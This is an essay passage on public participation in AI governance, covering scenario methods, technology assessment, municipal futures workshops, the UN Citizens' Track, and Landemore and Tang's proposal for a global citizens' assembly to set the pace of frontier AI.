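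In *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) argue that rules governing AI work only if someone can anticipate how AI will affect many kinds of people. They find serious flaws in current assessments and want companies and officials to go beyond compliance checklists. Their method adds written scenarios, which they expect to involve more people, describe the setting in which people use AI, and identify harms before they occur. The paper includes a guidebook for researchers, policymakers and legislators.

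The same researchers' earlier survey, in which Europeans wrote stories about AI and the news, suggests how this might work. Suppose a company's chatbot has become the usual homework tutor in several countries:

1. The company picks a use and a date, such as homework in 2029, and writes a short, neutral introduction to what the chatbot can do.
2. It recruits pupils, parents and teachers, including some who refuse to use the chatbot.
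3. Each person writes a story about someone like themselves, then says who could have prevented any harm in it.
4. Researchers list the harms and note which groups mentioned them.
5. For each serious harm, the company proposes a safeguard and asks the writers whether it would have changed their story.

A father might write about a son who stops asking classmates for help because the chatbot never makes him feel stupid. A checklist with a row for "harm to minors" could easily miss this, because the chatbot hasn't said anything harmful.

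As a sceptical regulator could point out, a story doesn't show how many boys behave like this, so it shouldn't replace measurements. But it can help the company decide what to measure. The company can now ask a few thousand pupils how often they work with classmates, which it might not have thought to do before.

It is harder to stop a company from choosing only the stories it likes. EU law requires companies to assess risks, but not to accept what the public says about those risks. The Commission could ask each company to publish every harm that participants raised and give a reason for each one it left out of its assessment.

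The legal route also suits fears better than hopes. Kieslich and colleagues want to identify what leads to desirable futures as well as undesirable ones, but a risk assessment has no obvious place for the desirable ones. A father's description of the homework he would like his son to have, for example, would have to go to the education ministry instead.

### Official scenarios and advice to parliaments

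Governments also commission their own scenarios. In 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. They ranged from one in which advanced systems behave unpredictably to one in which AI disappoints, which now looks the least likely of the five. In 2024, an OECD expert group on AI futures listed the benefits, risks and policies that it thought governments should prioritise.

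Both projects relied mainly on experts, so they can't establish what the public wants. Their influence is also hard to trace. The British scenarios came out so close to the summit that diplomats had presumably already settled most of its joint declaration. Ministers may still have used the scenarios to test later policies, but an outsider would need a record of officials changing a policy after such a test to show that the scenarios had any influence.

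Technology assessment, in which a public body advises a parliament on new technology, has a longer history of involving the public. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology held a conference of lay people, which supporters of technology assessment often say persuaded parliament to leave genetic engineering of animals out of a research programme. The Board advised parliament directly, so the participants' report had an obvious audience. But some politicians may already have disliked the research, so parliament might have made the same decision without the conference.

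Evaluators of technology assessment therefore look for changes in what politicians know and think, as well as in how they vote. This is fair, since a politician can learn a lot from a report and still have good reasons to vote against it. But this approach also makes it hard to prove that a report failed, because almost any report will have taught somebody something.

### Trials in three municipalities

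The EUARENAS project tested whether futures methods could give people more influence over local decisions. It studied local democracy, not AI, but it is useful here because municipal staff ran its workshops. *Democratising Futures, Reinvigorating Democracy?* (Trowbridge, 2024) describes trials in three European municipalities between November 2021 and May 2023. The researchers trained the staff, none of whom had run such workshops before, and asked them to recruit people whom local politics usually leaves out.

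In the first set of workshops, residents interviewed one another about their experience of local democracy. Interviewers started with one broad question and no script, so the person telling the story decided what mattered. Residents then sorted the stories into themes and used them to discuss which future they preferred, what might get in the way, and what had to change.

In the second set, residents and other local people together reviewed the present situation and signs of change, made models, collages or photographs of possible futures, and then worked out what actions would lead to them. This combines scenario-building, speculative design and a simple version of backcasting in one workshop.

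Recruiting participants was difficult. In one municipality, project staff felt that their colleagues had little interest in involving young people. Another was receiving people fleeing the war in Ukraine and struggled to find enough participants in time. Residents of both places were more used to voting than to workshops. Trowbridge suggests going to events that people already attend and asking for less than half a day of their time.

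Participants' feedback and the visions themselves suggest that the workshops helped people imagine the future. Much of the evidence comes from questionnaires, reports and debriefs by people who took part in the sessions or ran them. They are good judges of whether someone spoke in public for the first time, but not of whether a council later decided anything differently because of a workshop. Trowbridge relays a warning that officials, too, can engage in participation-washing by asking people only about unimportant matters. A municipality that holds an enjoyable workshop and then ignores the results could lose trust.

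### The Citizens' Track and the United Nations

Local councils can act on what their residents recommend, but the UN has much less power over AI, and its role is still taking shape. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI to assess the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which countries look for agreement, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026.

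The Citizens' Track is a campaign to give public deliberation a regular place in these talks. It began in March 2026 with an online meeting of more than 50 people, organised by the campaign group Connected by Data with the ISWE Foundation and a section of the Swiss foreign ministry. The organisers hoped to learn from a similar track for the UN climate talks, launched at the COP30 summit in 2025.

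Some people at the meeting were sceptical of the UN, citing reports of censored speeches at its AI for Good summit. Others worried that events for "stakeholders" mostly give power to people with money and specialist knowledge. Participants also debated the word "citizen", which can exclude immigrants and refugees.

The campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI, lists the Global AI Dialogues among its supporters, so the desirable futures that groups described in Nigeria, Japan and Germany could reach diplomats through the campaign, though diplomats do not have to respond to them. On 31 July, the campaign published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue, with practical steps for supporting a citizens' track, which suggests that the track did not win a secure place at the first one. By September, the organisers were designing a toolkit for community assemblies.

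Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes several ways to organise a worldwide discussion, including a network of local dialogues that follow a common framework, a discussion on digital platforms, and an expert group that pays existing assemblies to take up questions about AI. For instance, a standing climate assembly could consider AI's effects on the environment. Using existing assemblies looks promising because governments may already listen to them, but countries that have such assemblies would get most of the say.

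### Landemore's assembly for the pace of AI

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants the public to have a say in how fast companies develop the most powerful AI. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) recommended sortition for decisions about AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), which Landemore wrote with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and governments.

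Several heads of AI companies now say they want to slow down but can't do so alone. The companies are racing one another, and the United States is racing China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules. Landemore and Tang think both races resemble a "stag hunt". Hunters who stay together catch a stag, which feeds everyone for days. Each could leave to catch a hare, but prefers to only if the others seem likely to leave too.

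Suppose slowing down together is worth 10 points to each country, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A government that sees a 50% chance of its rival slowing down expects 5 points from slowing down and 6 from racing, so it races. If it becomes 70% confident that its rival will slow down, it expects 7 points from slowing down, so it slows down voluntarily.

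Governments therefore need assurance about what their rivals are doing. Landemore and Tang say this takes verification and a witness whom every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators see inside their systems, but the companies engage these evaluators and set the safety thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to trust them. An assembly could presumably question data-centre inspectors in public and announce whether it believed them, but it wouldn't carry out the inspections itself.

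All this depends on the stag being worth more than the hare. If a government assigns 12 points to a lead over a rival that has slowed down, it does better by racing whatever the rival does, and no witness will change its mind. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", which Hendrix quotes in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026), suggests a value closer to 12 than to 6. If so, the assembly would have to persuade leaders that a lead isn't worth having, which is much harder than reassuring them.

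### Mandate, expertise, speed and enforcement

This assembly would be unelected, but supporters can answer that the people now making decisions at AI companies are too, as Austin (2026) says of Sam Altman in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*. A slower pace also has public support, at least in the United States. Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

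However, the questions in those polls differed. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Tang, that polls give only broad indications of what people might think of particular proposals. An assembly could be more specific.

A global assembly's mandate would also be open to dispute. If it had 1,000 members, allocated by population, about 170 would come from China and 40 from the United States. The organisers would probably need the Chinese government's permission to recruit there, and Americans would wonder whether those 170 could speak freely. Without Chinese members, China would have no reason to trust the assembly's conclusions. Anonymous voting would help a little, but it wouldn't make members feel freer to speak in discussion.

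Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* suggests that the heads of AI companies may be better placed than elected leaders to run a global deliberation, because they can use their products to ask hundreds of millions of people the same question in a week. The technology does make this possible, but it seems unwise to let a company run the vote on whether it should slow down.

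Lack of expertise is less of a problem than critics might expect. Mead thought the members of the Snohomish assembly probably knew more about AI than the councillors who would vote on their proposals. But the assembly was writing rules for a county office. Deciding whether a particular model is safe enough to build takes more expertise, because it means judging technical evidence that experts dispute.

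*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* sensibly proposes that an assembly should set limits in advance, officials should act within them during an emergency, and an assembly should later review whether the officials acted legitimately. For instance, members might decide that a developer must stop if outside testers can't rule out a certain danger, and leave the testers to judge whether they can.

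This would also help with speed, which is otherwise a serious weakness. Snohomish took almost exactly a year to go from the council's vote to the assembly's report, far longer than Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* replies that panels chosen by lottery can reconvene fast enough to keep up with technology. That may be true once a panel exists, but setting up a global one is slow. In early 2024, Landemore described plans to launch a permanent global assembly at a UN summit that September. In March 2025, Patel and Wilson wrote in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that the assembly was still being set up and would begin with climate.

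Tang's usual example of a faster process comes from Taiwan. In 2024, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers asking what to do about online scams, many of which used fake videos of celebrities. About 450 people, chosen to resemble the population, discussed the problem online in small groups. Within months, parliament passed a law that made platforms share liability for scam adverts they failed to deal with.

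This record is much better than that of most exercises on AI, and it shows that deliberation needn't take a year. But the exercise also had unusual advantages that an assembly on the pace of AI would lack. Tang, who put the question to the public, was the digital minister at the time and could start acting on the answer. Nearly everyone dislikes scams, and Taiwan could enforce the law against any platform that wanted to sell adverts there.

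Enforcement is the hardest of the four problems. The assembly would have no inspectors or penalties, and the Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown. The UN couldn't easily provide enforcement either, since the United States and China can each veto a binding resolution in the Security Council. Landemore and Tang reply that a stag hunt needs trust, not coercion. If they are right about what governments want, the assembly could make a real difference. Otherwise, the race would continue, though the assembly would still produce a public statement of what people from many countries consider too fast, which opposition parties and courts could use.

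### What helps a government use the results

Cases like Taiwan and Snohomish suggest that a public body is more likely to use what people tell it under certain conditions, such as when officials promise to reply and set money aside. The cases can't prove that these conditions cause this, because officials who meet them probably wanted to act already. The conditions are still worth asking for because they at least show which officials are serious.

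The results should go to a named person with power over the decision. "Government", the answer that groups gave in the Global AI Dialogues, is too vague. For the ministry planning AI tutors, the recipient could be the official who signs the tutoring contracts. She should attend the last day of the workshop, because she may know that a proposal is illegal, or that a small change would make it possible.

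She also needs a duty to reply by a deadline. Snohomish's council agreed to respond, but The Herald mentions no date, and without one residents can't easily tell a slow reply from a refusal. The ministry could promise to accept, accept with changes or reject every proposal within 90 days, and to give a reason. Participants could also help draft the rules, so that fewer proposals fail because officials can't turn them into law. In the essay collection *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Claudia Chwalisz examines the permanent Paris Citizens' Assembly, which has used this kind of joint drafting. Other contributors warn that online platforms can attract many participants without giving them real influence unless an institution commits to the results.

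The results should reach officials before they buy a tool, because choosing a different one is much easier for them than cancelling a purchase. When Snohomish's participants saw the county's list of AI tools, one asked why they were there at all. The organisers should find out when the next contract, budget or law is due, then work backwards to the date of the invitation letters. If the ministry's contract expires in June 2028 and the assembly needs a year, as Snohomish's did, the letters may have to go out before the end of 2027.

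The last condition is funding for the work that follows the event. Foundations often pay for the event itself, but somebody also has to draft the rules, train staff and check a year later whether anything changed. The ministry could reserve a tenth of its budget to reconvene the participants, show them what it did, and ask whether this is what they meant. In Snohomish, the proposed oversight board could do some of this work if the council creates and funds it.
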